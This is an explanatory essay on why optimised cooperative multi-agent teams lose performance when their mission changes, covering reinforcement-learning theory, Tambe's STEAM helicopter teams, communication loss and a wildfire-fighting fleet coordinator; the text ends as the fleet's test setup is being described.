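# Why optimised multi-agent teams fail when the mission changes, and how their robustness is tested

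## Team policies, fixed objectives and the ways a mission can change

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of agents that share one goal and each choose their own actions. The agents can be warehouse robots, firefighting aircraft, traffic signals or computer programs. Engineers often train such teams by cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the agents attempt a task repeatedly, usually in simulation, and a learning algorithm adjusts their behaviour to raise a single reward that the whole team receives. This approach works out one solution for the team and then gives each member its part, an idea that *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s.

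A team that has learned one task well may do badly at a similar one. The mission might change because a fire starts in a different valley, an opponent changes tactics, an operator issues a new order, or a robot of another make joins the fleet. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) use "brittleness" to mean the performance a team loses under conditions it did not meet in training. Robustness is the performance it keeps while the change lasts. Resilience is the performance it regains after a disturbance has ended, though systems engineers often use the term to include absorbing the disturbance as well.

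Optimisation itself may make teams brittle, or the cause may only be optimisation on too narrow a range of tasks. Engineers should optimise less in the first case and train teams on a wider range of tasks in the second. It is also unclear whether each agent should adapt alone to whatever it sees or the agents should change plans together.

### A team of two

The smallest useful example is a team of two. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained a speaker and a listener to reach a landmark. The speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends the listener a message, which is a short list of numbers. The listener sees where the landmarks are and moves. Both get the same reward, which depends on the listener's distance from the right landmark. Through trial and error, the two agents develop their own code linking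 messages to colours.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action, and the joint policy is the set of all the members' rules. The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's version it consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set of actions for each;
- the possible states of the world, with a distribution over starting states;
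- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with their probabilities;
- a horizon (the number of steps), or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, each agent chooses an action based on its own history of actions and observations. The agents' combined action moves the world to a new state and earns the team a single reward, and each agent then receives its own partial observation of the result. An agent's policy does not take the reward as an input, so if only the reward changes, a fixed policy will keep choosing actions in the same way.

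Learning would be even harder if each agent had only its own view during training, so most methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use the full state, the other agents' policies and anything else the simulator provides. After deployment, each agent acts only on its local history. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term, and he applies it to any method that trains with information the agents don't have during execution.

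One family of these methods relies on value factorisation. Let Q(h, a) stand for the return the team can expect if its members, with histories h, take the joint action a and then carry on with their policies. Ten agents with five actions apiece have nearly ten million joint actions, too many to compare at every step. Value decomposition networks approximate the joint value by a sum of per-agent parts:

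Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Each agent then takes the action with the highest value in its own part, and these choices together maximise the sum. A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with any function that never falls when one agent's value rises. With both methods, the agents' separate best choices must together form the team's best choice. Coordination matters most where one agent's choice depends on what another does in the same time step, and Amato warns that the QMIX factorisation should fail there.

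### What "optimal" means, and what it leaves open

The score of a joint policy π is its expected return in the training task:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The expectation is over that task's starting states, transitions and observations. An optimal joint policy has the highest J among all joint policies in which each agent acts on its local history, regardless of how the team would perform on any other task.

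J can be written as a sum over possible runs, with each run's return weighted by its probability. A history that the team never reaches in training has probability zero, so J doesn't depend on what the policy does there. Changing an optimal policy to take the worst available action at such a history would leave its score unchanged. If a later mission does reach that history, the difference in return between the original and changed policies can be as large as the rewards allow.

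Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, compared three agents that performed equally well in training but differently on new images. Each agent has to name the item of clothing in an image. It receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess, and the episode continues until it gets the answer right. The first agent, trained with a standard algorithm called DQN, gives the same answer at every step. The second guesses at random after a first mistake, and the third works through the possible answers by elimination. The DQN agent did worst on new images because it kept repeating its first guess when that guess was wrong. The new images came from the same source as the training images, so the gap appeared without any change of mission. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy that maximises return in one model consistent with the training data can do arbitrarily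 worse in new situations than the best policy for an agent unsure which model is true.

Real teams are not even optimal, because solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes, in the worst case, time that grows roughly doubly exponentially. Training therefore stops at something close to the best score, which more policies can reach. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem on how badly such near-optimal policies can do when the environment changes. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is in the top-left corner 99% of the time, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 may accept it. If the cheese is then elsewhere in 90% of new mazes, and each such miss loses at least 0.5, the expected shortfall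 is at least 0.45. These numbers are illustrative, but the theorem covers the general case. It shows that such a policy exists among the near-optimal ones, though not that training will pick it.

A policy's regret is how far its return in a given scenario falls short of the return of the best policy for that scenario. Experimenters rarely know the best policy, so they measure regret against the best one in their comparison.

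Both results concern a single agent, but teams can also have several equally good joint policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (*A New Formalism*, 2021) describes robots that must swerve to avoid each other. In some training runs the robots learn to swerve left, and in others right. Either convention works perfectly within a run, but when robots from different runs are paired, they crash half the time.

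### What can change

Any difference between the conditions of training and the conditions a policy meets later is a distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. They write the probability of a single step, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, as a product:

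p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change on its own. The table applies the scheme to the speaker and listener. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran the two shifts labelled "tested"; the others are hypothetical.

| What changes | Meaning | Speaker and listener |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The layout and look of the world at the outset | The landmarks take on new colours (tested) |
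| Observations | What an agent sees of the same state | The speaker's colour sensor drifts |
| Policy execution | How the machine turns the learned policy into a choice | A cheaper chip rounds the listener's numbers |
| Dynamics | What follows from the same action in the same state | The floor becomes slippery |
| Reward | What the same events are worth | The landmark farthest from the old goal becomes the target (tested) |

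Some of the boundaries in the table are not obvious. Noise added to an action after the policy has chosen it counts as changed dynamics. A target in a new place counts as a changed starting state, as long as the rule for rewarding arrival stays the same. Moving obstacles count as a shift only if the rule that governs their movement changes, however different each step looks.

The table has no row for changes in teammates. If the speaker adopts a new code, the listener's surroundings have in effect changed, since messages now lead to different rewards. For the team as a whole, only the joint policy has changed. Wibowo and colleagues say that the classification depends on which view one takes. For teams, it is safer to treat a changed teammate as a sixth kind of change. *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists new partners and changed team sizes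 alongside changed objectives and surroundings.

Distinguishing between types of change matters in practice. Wibowo and colleagues trained single agents to reach a target on a grid, changed one factor after 250 of 400 episodes, and let learning continue. When the obstacles began to move, the average success rate fell from 96% to 80% for DQN and from 73% to 46% for PPO, another standard algorithm. When the agent's view was shifted by one cell, DQN fell from 96% to 44%, while PPO rose slightly from 73% to 76%. These are averages of five runs, and results varied widely between runs. Still, DQN did better under the first change and PPO under the second, so neither can be called "robust to distribution shift" in general.

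A mission shift is a distribution shift in what the team has to achieve or in the scenario it faces. The scenario often includes a regime, a setting that the team does not control and that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as an opponent's tactics. A held-out scenario is one that testers keep out of training and use only for measurement.

Changed goals and changed conditions need separate treatment. The goal has changed if the old reward function no longer scores the team correctly. If it still does, only the conditions have changed. When only the reward changes, a frozen policy behaves exactly as before, because the reward is not one of its inputs. The listener goes to the old landmark as skilfully as before, but the score falls. Changed conditions can break the behaviour itself. The mouse falls between the two cases because, although its reward never changed, it acts in the new mazes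 as though its goal were to find corners.

### Four candidate causes of brittleness

By the tie argument, teams may fail because training scores them only on the situations they visit. Their behaviour elsewhere is an incidental result of the algorithm and the starting point. If this is the main cause, a team that trains on the missing situations should recover most of its performance with the same amount of training, while further optimisation on the old situations should help little.

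A narrow task also gives no reward for spare capacity. If every training episode ends before the fuel runs low, a fuel reserve earns no reward, and optimisation removes it if carrying it slows the aircraft. Similarly, a speaker that has only needed three messages gains nothing by keeping a fourth. Of the four explanations, this one comes closest to blaming optimisation itself, since a less optimised team might have kept some spare capacity by chance. A sign of this problem is that the team knows what has changed but lacks the means to respond.

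Training also fits each agent to its teammates' trained behaviour. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes this as learning arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together, and exposes them through cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs form a team. Such coordination is implicit, because it works only if each agent behaves as the others expect. A team that relies on it should do worse when an equally competent stranger replaces one of its members, even though the task is the same. Coordination can also fail when the teammates stay the same. Identical agents need some asymmetry to divide up work, and *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) argues that either the surroundings or the team's own protocol can supply it, but that the two are interchangeable only within the training distribution. For example, two identical robots that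 have learned to split up according to who starts nearer the door get stuck when both start at the same distance.

The remaining candidate is that some agents notice a change more readily than others. In the colour experiment, the speaker sees colours it has never seen before, while the listener sees a message and landmark positions much like the old ones. Detection is slow even with information that a deployed agent lacks. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran a detector that checked the team's return after every episode, which a deployed agent does not see. On average, it took about 250 episodes to flag the changed reward and about 260 to flag the new colours. A more sensitive version needed 104 and 52, but raised about 300 false alarms before any change. With only three runs per setting, the exact delays mean little, but detection was clearly late. A single detector for the whole team also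 cannot show which agent would have noticed first.

In *Position*, which argues for coordination after training, Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) regard this as a structural defect, because decentralised execution gives the team no channel through which to realign and more training cannot create one. They call this the recoverability gap. They propose a coordinator that sees the state of the whole team and periodically sends each agent a role or a subgoal. They accept that it adds overhead, delay and a new way to fail, and they confine the claim to fleets that an operator already monitors centrally, such as warehouse robots. Even there, the claim seems to need a further condition. If every agent can tell the new situation from the old by its own observations, and training covered both, the team can switch together without a channel. The gap arises when some agents can tell and others cannot.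 Telling all the agents at once should then help, but telling only some of them could do harm.

Agents coordinate explicitly when they represent their shared goal and one another's commitments, and communicate or switch plans together when these change, as the theory of joint intentions prescribes. Whether this is worth the overhead depends on quantities that a toy example can show.

### Two robots and a changed payoff

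The following example is illustrative. Two robots each go North or South, and the team receives one payoff.

| Joint choice | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both North | 10 | 0 |
| Both South | 6 | 6 |
| Split | −20 | −20 |

Before the shift, the optimal joint policy is for both robots to choose North. Value factorisation finds this policy, though somewhat by luck. The additive table that best fits the four payoffs, equally weighted, gives −4 for both North, −6 for a split and −8 for both South. Every entry differs from the true payoff by 14, but each robot's own term is still higher for North than for South. Amato allows that a poor approximation may still lead the agents to the best actions.

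After the shift, suppose each robot notices the change with independent probability p, and a robot that notices switches to South. Both switch with probability p² and earn 6. Exactly one switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which costs 20. If neither switches they earn 0. The expected payoff is

6p² − 40p(1 − p) = 46p² − 40p

At p = 0.7 that comes to −5.46, whereas two robots that ignore the change earn 0. Individual adaptation beats the old policy only when p exceeds about 0.87. Better sensing makes the team worse off until p reaches about 0.43, where it loses 8.70. The best available payoff is 6, so the regret is 6 for the team that never adapts and 11.46 for the adaptive team at p = 0.7.

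Robots that reason about each other still have this problem. Suppose a robot has noticed the change and knows that its partner will switch if it notices too. At p = 0.7, switching has an expected value of −1.8 and staying has an expected value of −14, so the robot should switch. Its partner reasons the same way. Each robot makes the best response to the other's policy, but together they do worse than if both had agreed never to switch.

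Now suppose a robot that notices can send a message, which lowers the team's payoff by 1 in total whether one or both robots notice. At p = 0.7, at least one robot notices 91% of the time. Both robots then go South, so the expected payoff is 0.91 × 5 = 4.55.

If exactly one robot notices and its message is lost, it goes South alone and the team receives −21. With a loss rate of q, the payoff at p = 0.7 is 4.55 − 10.92q, which falls below 0 when more than about 42% of messages are lost. Beyond that rate the team does better to keep the old policy, although sending messages still beats switching silently until about 92% are lost. The team can tolerate less message loss when its robots have poorer senses. At p = 0.3 the payoff falls below 0 at a loss rate of about 23%, because both robots notice less often and a larger share of the switches depends on a message getting through.

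## Simulated helicopter teams whose fixed plans broke down

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California wrote software pilots for a military training simulator. In one scenario, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flies to a holding point. One or two scouts then go ahead to inspect the position from which the company will attack. When the scouts report back, the others move up, fire from behind cover and return to base together.

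Each pilot was a separate program, and the programmers added special coordination plans for when pilots had to act together. One plan made a scout tell the waiting helicopters that it had finished. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, reports that such plans were adequate for two or three pilots facing a few enemy vehicles. As the teams grew and human pilots specified more complex missions, coordination repeatedly failed in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. Another pilot finished processing its orders early and set off for the battle alone.

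Programmers wrote these plans by hand, without a learning algorithm or optimisation against a reward, so the case shows the weakness of fixed coordination, not of optimisation. Still, the plans covered only the interactions that the programmers had foreseen, much as training scores a team only on the situations it encounters.

The programmers first responded by adding a plan for each new failure. But they could discover a failure only when it occurred, and larger scenarios kept producing more. Tambe attributes the problem to the pilots' programs, each of which described the pilot's own activities and represented its teammates only implicitly, in the coordination plans. A waiting pilot had a rule for responding to the scout's message, but its program did not represent scouting as a joint task that could fail.

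### Joint intentions and SharedPlans

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs and the rules of the road, but they are not a team. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts them with a convoy, whose drivers have decided to go somewhere together. The difference matters when something unexpected happens. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes driver A leading driver B until B knows the way home, with each intending to play a part for as long as the other does. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. If A makes a turn, B may conclude that A can no longer lead. Even if both drivers mean well, neither can be sure how the other will interpret a manoeuvre.

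Their remedy is a definition of joint commitment. It relies on mutual belief, which means that every member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. In the version that Tambe uses, a team is jointly committed to a goal p when:

- the members mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually know that all of them want p to become true;
- until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a "weak goal".

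A member with a weak goal to achieve p either is still pursuing p, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and has committed itself to making this mutually believed. A goal becomes irrelevant when the reason for pursuing it has gone.

Levesque and colleagues reject a simpler definition that treats the team as one agent with one goal, because members can learn different things. If only one member discovers that the goal is impossible, that member has to give it up, and the team no longer shares the goal even though the others don't know this. Under the weak-goal definition, the member's commitment then becomes a duty to tell the others, so they can keep working without constantly checking on their partners. They may spend time on a futile goal, but the joint effort would collapse if they all gave up at the first doubt. A joint intention is a joint commitment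 to carry out an action together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

A rival theory, SharedPlans, builds teamwork out of individual intentions. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use the example of Kate and Dan making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together, so they must agree on how to make it. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, but they must not both plan to use the same pan at the same time. To have a collaborative plan, the members must mutually believe in a recipe, which may be incomplete, and have individual or collaborative plans for its parts. Each must also intend that the whole action be done and that the others succeed in their parts. Because Dan intends Kate's appetiser to succeed as well as his lasagne, he has a reason to tell her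 that he needs the pan. Joint intentions give agents a rule about when to communicate, whereas agents using SharedPlans have to work this out from how their actions depend on one another.

### How STEAM uses them

Tambe's system, STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), builds on joint intentions and, like SharedPlans, requires the members to agree on each joint step. It consists of about 300 general rules, which a simulated pilot uses alongside its knowledge of flying and fighting.

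The pilots' programs consist of operators, which are small plans with rules for starting, acting and stopping. STEAM adds team operators, such as "engage", which belong to the whole company or to a subteam. Each pilot also keeps its own copy of the team state, a record of the team's mutual beliefs. To start a team operator, the leader broadcasts a request and the others confirm in turn. The operator begins only when everyone has confirmed, so no pilot sets off alone. If the answers do not arrive in time, the leader repeats the request.

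A team operator can end only through a change to the team state. A pilot that privately learns something that should end the operator first broadcasts it to the team, so a commander can no longer leave an engagement without the others knowing. The message also includes any information the next task requires. For example, a pilot that spots enemy tanks tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives the tanks' position and direction so that the others can evade them.

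Role monitoring handles the case of the crashed scout. For each team operator, the designer specifies how the joint task depends on its members' roles. The task may need every role (an AND-combination) or only one of them (an OR-combination). One role may also depend on another, as when every helicopter in a formation relies on the leader. The operator for waiting while scouts inspect the battle position is an AND-combination of the scouts' role and the waiting pilots' role, so if the scout crashes, the others can infer that the joint task has become impossible.

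The team then starts another team operator, repair. Each pilot looks for a member or subteam able to take over the missing role, ruling out any whose current duties are critical. The substitute announces the change to everyone and drops its old, less important commitments. In one of the early failures, the company waited indefinitely because its orders had assigned nobody to scout. With STEAM, another subteam volunteers. Repair does not always succeed. When the scout crashes, the company with STEAM concludes that the mission has failed and flies home instead of waiting for a message that cannot come.

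### When a message is worth sending

If pilots announced every start and stop, the traffic would overload the team, and in hostile surroundings each transmission is also a risk. Joint intentions require mutual belief, which sometimes exists without a message because everyone can see the same thing. STEAM therefore compares costs, using these quantities:

- τ, the probability that some teammates do not already know the fact;
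- Cmt, the cost to the team of miscoordinated termination, when some members stop a joint task and others carry on;
- Cc, the cost of communicating.

Let B be the benefit of ending the task. A message gives the team B − Cc, provided that it arrives. Silence gives B − τ·Cmt on average. A pilot should therefore speak when

τ·Cmt > Cc

Sometimes the pilot is not sure that the task has to end, because a distant tank may or may not threaten the route. Let δ be the probability that it does, and Cn the nuisance cost of calling off the task for nothing. The pilot should then announce the end of the task only when

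δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn

STEAM also allows a weaker message that only warns of a threat. It has no nuisance cost, but if the threat is real, it benefits the team less than a clear instruction to stop. Cε is the difference in benefit.

STEAM uses only the values low, medium and high, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the penalty for sending a message is 2. For a waypoint passed in clear weather, suppose τ = 0.2 and Cmt = 5. The expected penalty for silence is then 1, which is less than 2, so the pilot says nothing. In fog, τ might rise to 0.8. The expected penalty for silence would then be 4, so the pilot would report the waypoint.

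For a tank on the route, let Cmt be 100 and τ again 0.2. If the tank certainly blocks the route, the expected cost of silence is 20, so the pilot speaks. If the probability δ that it blocks the route is only 0.3 and the cost of a false alarm is 10, the left side of the second rule is 6 and the right side is 9, so the pilot should not call off the flight plan. With Cε = 5, however, a warning is better than silence by 0.3 × (20 − 5) − 2 = 2.5. For these costs, the pilot should stay silent when δ is below about 0.13, warn the others when it is between about 0.13 and 0.67, and tell them to stop when it is higher.

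### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rule on three versions of a four-helicopter company. The balanced team used the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team spoke only when miscoordination would be very costly. Each flew the attack mission under six conditions:

1. normal conditions;
2. shared radio channels, so that all pilots heard messages previously meant for the commander alone;
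3. as in 2, with a higher cost of communication;
4. as in 3, with less need for the helicopters to attack simultaneously;
5. normal conditions, but with poor visibility;
6. as in 5, with the option of halting at certain places on the way.

The balanced team completed the mission every time. It sent fewer messages under conditions 2 to 4 and more under conditions 5 and 6. The cautious team also completed every mission, but needed 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle even under normal conditions. Tambe designed condition 2 partly to get this team moving again. In that condition it reached the battle position, but further missing messages left some of its members stranded there.

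These changes suited STEAM because its rules already accounted for what changed, such as visibility or the penalty for sending a message. They show that a team can adjust how much it communicates, but they do not test how it handles a mission nobody had prepared for.

In the transport scenario, escort helicopters meet transport helicopters at a rendezvous and protect them on the way to a landing zone. In the original test, the reckless team did the job properly with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team. When Tambe made the transports arrive late, the balanced team still performed the mission but the reckless team did not. Most of the balanced team's messages were useful only when the schedule slipped, so a designer who had tuned the team on the original scenario might well have removed them.

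Constant communication also limited team size. On a single workstation, the cautious team could run in real time with at most six agents in the attack scenario and seven in the transport one. The balanced teams regularly took part in large exercises, and Tambe reports that expert human pilots assessed STEAM teams favourably in about ten of them.

If teamwork rules are general, they should carry over to other missions. All 283 STEAM rules from the attack scenario worked in the transport scenario without any new coordination rules. In RoboCup, a simulated football tournament, only 110 rules (38%) carried over. The players could not reliably recognise what others were doing, including when a teammate had failed to complete a pass, so the rules for monitoring and repair had little information to use. Even in the transport scenario, about 1,050 of each pilot's 1,333 rules were not STEAM rules,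 and experts still had to supply the knowledge of how to fly the new mission.

### When messages do not arrive

Explicit coordination depends on communication, but when the mission changes, jamming, broken radios or hills may block messages. STEAM's decision rule assumes that messages arrive. Levesque and colleagues also exclude cases where members cannot communicate, and assume that a team can always eventually reach the right mutual belief.

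That assumption fails in the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised it in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals must attack together or not at all, and the enemy may capture any messenger between them. The first general sends a time for the attack, but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, and then needs to know that it arrived. However many messages get through, the general who sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

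Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), prove that under any correct protocol the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge, which has the same endless structure as mutual belief. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that when message delivery cannot be guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Taken literally, this means that a team with unreliable radios cannot form a new joint commitment by radio.

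Most teams can manage without the certainty that the proof rules out. If each message has a 30% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, all five copies of a message will be lost only about 0.24% of the time. In the two-robot example, too, messages were worth sending until losses became fairly heavy. But sending more copies doesn't help when a jammer or a mountain cuts off a pilot for the rest of the mission.

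Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, instead plan for the loss of communication. Two simulated robots must reach separate targets without coming too close to each other. Each can take a short route through a lower valley or a riskier one through an upper valley, beside a lake. While communication works, the robots share their positions and choose a joint action. When it fails, each robot simulates its partner using the agreed policy and the partner's last known position. It then chooses a joint action for itself and the simulated partner, and carries out its own part.

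This works well if the robots' paths depend little on each other. Karabag and colleagues measure the dependence by total correlation:

C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, Xᵢ is the path of agent i, and X is the path of the whole team. C is zero when the paths are independent. If v is the probability of success with full communication, the probability of success with no communication is at least v − √(1 − e^(−C)).

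The baseline policy maximised success on the assumption that communication would always work. It sent both robots through the lower valley, where they had to take turns, and succeeded with probability 0.99. Without communication, this fell to 0.82. The second policy also had to keep dependence between the robots and path length low. It sent the robots through different valleys and succeeded with probability 0.97 whether or not they could communicate. Its total correlation was 2.44, compared with 13.817 for the baseline. At that value, the formal guarantee is a success probability of only about 0.015, far below the measured 0.97.

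The experiment separates the effect of optimisation from the effect of the chosen objective, because both policies were optimised but only the baseline's objective ignored the loss of communication. Including dependence in the objective lowered performance by two percentage points with a working radio and raised it by fifteen without one. However, the task offered a second valley, and some tasks will have no such alternative. The method also protects against lost communication but not against a changed mission. Each robot's simulated partner keeps following the old plan, so the simulation becomes wrong if the real partner learns of a new goal while the radio is down.

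Later work on learned teams shows the problem and partial remedies. *MUTE* (2026) reports that the win rates of several communicating teams collapsed on some tasks once 20–30% of messages were missing. The MUTE method trains a team to do without messages that do not improve its results. On one combat map, it still won about 90% of the time with nearly 80% of messages missing. On a variant of a task called Hallway, it scored only 0.157 across all loss rates, on a scale where 1 is best, although all six rivals scored lower.

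Other teams cope with gaps in communication by replanning often. The robots in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) trained with perfect communication but planned only a short way ahead. Their performance declined gradually as they lost more messages. With 95% of messages lost, only one robot in the illustrated run completed its task.

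Agents can also train with some messages missing, a method that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) traces to earlier work on "message dropout". In *UC-PSRO* (2026), a swarm trained with steadily worsening communication succeeded more often as testers removed more of its messages. The paper's tentative explanation is that training made each agent's own policy more decisive, which happened to suit the task. If so, the swarm became robust partly by coordinating less, which would not help on a mission that requires close coordination.

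*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) lists several simpler remedies, including reusing the last message that arrived. This works for information that changes slowly, such as a teammate's position, but less well for orders, because after a change of mission the stored message describes the old mission. Language-model teams that receive notices late have a similar problem.

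### Costs and tasks set by hand

STEAM's rule depends on accurate estimates. The pilots infer τ from what their teammates can probably see, but the designer supplies Cmt and Cc. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) measured how much performance this crude approach loses. In their model, an escort helicopter and a transport fly towards a destination, with an enemy radar somewhere along the route. The escort can destroy the radar. The transport must fly low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar has been destroyed. It may see this happen, or the escort can tell it, which incurs a penalty.

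Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty for sending the message and the transport's chance of seeing the escort destroy the radar, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared each communication policy with a "locally optimal" one, which calculates the full expected consequences of sending the message when the radar is destroyed.

| Escort's policy | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| STEAM, low Cmt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
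| STEAM, medium Cmt | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |

Rough settings thus cut the average loss by about half or more, and choosing low or medium made little difference to that average. The largest losses were still serious. For any one combination of message cost and visibility, STEAM either always sent a message or never did. The better policy also depended on how far the transport still had to fly, since an earlier message saves more time. STEAM sent too many messages when message cost was high and the transport was unlikely to see the event. Tambe had noticed this overcommunication in the earlier helicopter teams and treated it as an exception, but in the model it was a general tendency.

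The same analysis counts against a strict reading of joint intentions. In many of the combinations, the best policy sometimes left the transport uninformed, because mutual belief brought too little benefit to justify sending a message. When the transport was likely to see the event, the escort did even better by waiting one step and sending a message only if the transport had not sped up. These calculations took under five seconds in this small model, but the time required grows exponentially with mission length. Pynadath and Tambe also assumed perfect channels, so their figures do not resolve the objection about lost messages.

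A mission shift makes hand-set costs riskier. If late arrival now matters far more, the old Cmt is wrong, and someone has to supply a new value because STEAM cannot detect the error.

The designer must also decide which tasks are joint, what ends them and how they depend on the members' roles. A STEAM pilot tells its teammates about a fact only when it matches a condition listed for a team operator. One early company ran out of ammunition but did not infer that its mission was over. STEAM handles this case because the designer has defined "engage" as a joint task that becomes impossible once no member can do its part.

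The objection is sound, but the designer has less to foresee than before. The attack scenario needed 17 team operators. Tambe estimates that equivalent hand-written coordination would have needed at least 51 special communication operators, and probably more than a hundred to allow for different costs and probabilities. The team operators were also easier to change. When experts decided that the company should evade enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the programmers had to write the evasive manoeuvres, but they needed only one new stopping condition to make all the pilots abandon the flight plan together.

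Tambe also ran initial experiments that added learning to STEAM. After a formation leader crashed and another pilot worked out that it should take over, that pilot stored a specific rule for the next time. Tambe suggests that a practised team could rely mostly on such learned rules and return to STEAM's general rules when something unanticipated happened. The general rules would still cover only the joint tasks that a designer had named.

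## A firefighting fleet moved to a fire it was not trained on

The helicopter teams failed with plans that programmers had written by hand. Çetinkaya and colleagues instead used optimisation to train a coordinator to direct ten firefighting aircraft against wildfires on one map. They then tested it on fires on another map with no further training. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) defines this kind of test as zero-shot transfer. The aircraft and the orders available to them stayed the same, and only the scenario changed.

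### Ten aircraft and 17 tactics

The simulation comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Sensitivity analysis of aerial wildfire fighting tactics with heterogeneous fleets* (Cigal, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare ways of suppressing a fire. Each map covers ten by ten kilometres and is divided into cells. Fire spreads between cells at a speed that depends on fuel, terrain and weather. The Palisades scenario reproduces the Californian fire of January 2025, and the Pyrenees scenario is a hypothetical fire near a small mountain town. In every episode, the fire starts at a random point within a region of four square kilometres. The fleet sets off an hour later in Palisades and half an hour later in the Pyrenees.

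The fleet has five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. A seaplane carries up to 1,300 kg and can fly for seven hours, but it needs a long stretch of open water to refill. An electric aircraft carries 360 kg and flies for 27 minutes on a charge, but it can refill from ponds close to the fire.

Every ten minutes a single coordinator, which is a neural network, reads the state of the mission and gives each aircraft a tactic. A tactic has three parts:

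- what to protect, which can be urban areas, water sources, highly combustible vegetation or slopes where fire would climb (a fifth option is to help build a suppression line around the fire);
- how to follow the target, either by moving on once it has burnt out or by chasing the fastest-spreading fire around it;
- how to drop the water, either over as much burning ground as possible or along the fire's edge to complete a line.

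That makes 20 combinations, but the suppression line allows only one way of following and dropping, which leaves 17. With ten aircraft, the coordinator chooses among 17¹⁰ (about two trillion) joint orders at each step. Each aircraft then picks its own target by scoring the burning positions with weights fixed for its class.

The measure of effectiveness for a mission is

M = 1 − ¼ (B/Bₘₐₓ + K/Kₘₐₓ + G/Gₘₐₓ + L/Lₘₐₓ) − F

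B is the burnt area, K its cost, G the emissions and L the number of lives lost. Each maximum is the most that the region could lose. F is 1 if the fire leaves the map and 0 otherwise. M lies between −1 and 1, and an escaped fire scores 0 at best, however little it has burnt. Average scores therefore depend mainly on how many fires stay within the map. They are also hard to compare between maps. The maximum loss of life is 300,000 in Palisades and 10,000 in the Pyrenees, so one death lowers M thirty times as much in the Pyrenees.

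The coordinator's reward at each step is the change in M. A mission lasts at most 24 hours, or 144 steps, and training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. An escape at the last step therefore lowers the total discounted reward by only about a quarter as much as one at the first step. This means that delaying an escape earns some credit in training but none in the final score, which depends only on whether an escape happened.

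Çetinkaya and colleagues trained three coordinators with PPO for 150,000 simulated missions each. One trained only on Palisades fires and one only on Pyrenees fires. The third trained on both, with half of its parallel simulations running each scenario.

### Scoring every policy on the same fires

After training, the researchers froze the policies and ran each one on 1,000 new fires per map. They tested every policy and two baselines with the same starting points and weather. One baseline, "random tactics", gives each aircraft a new tactic at random every ten minutes. The other, a heuristic, has the electric aircraft protect water sources and the seaplanes protect urban areas throughout the mission.

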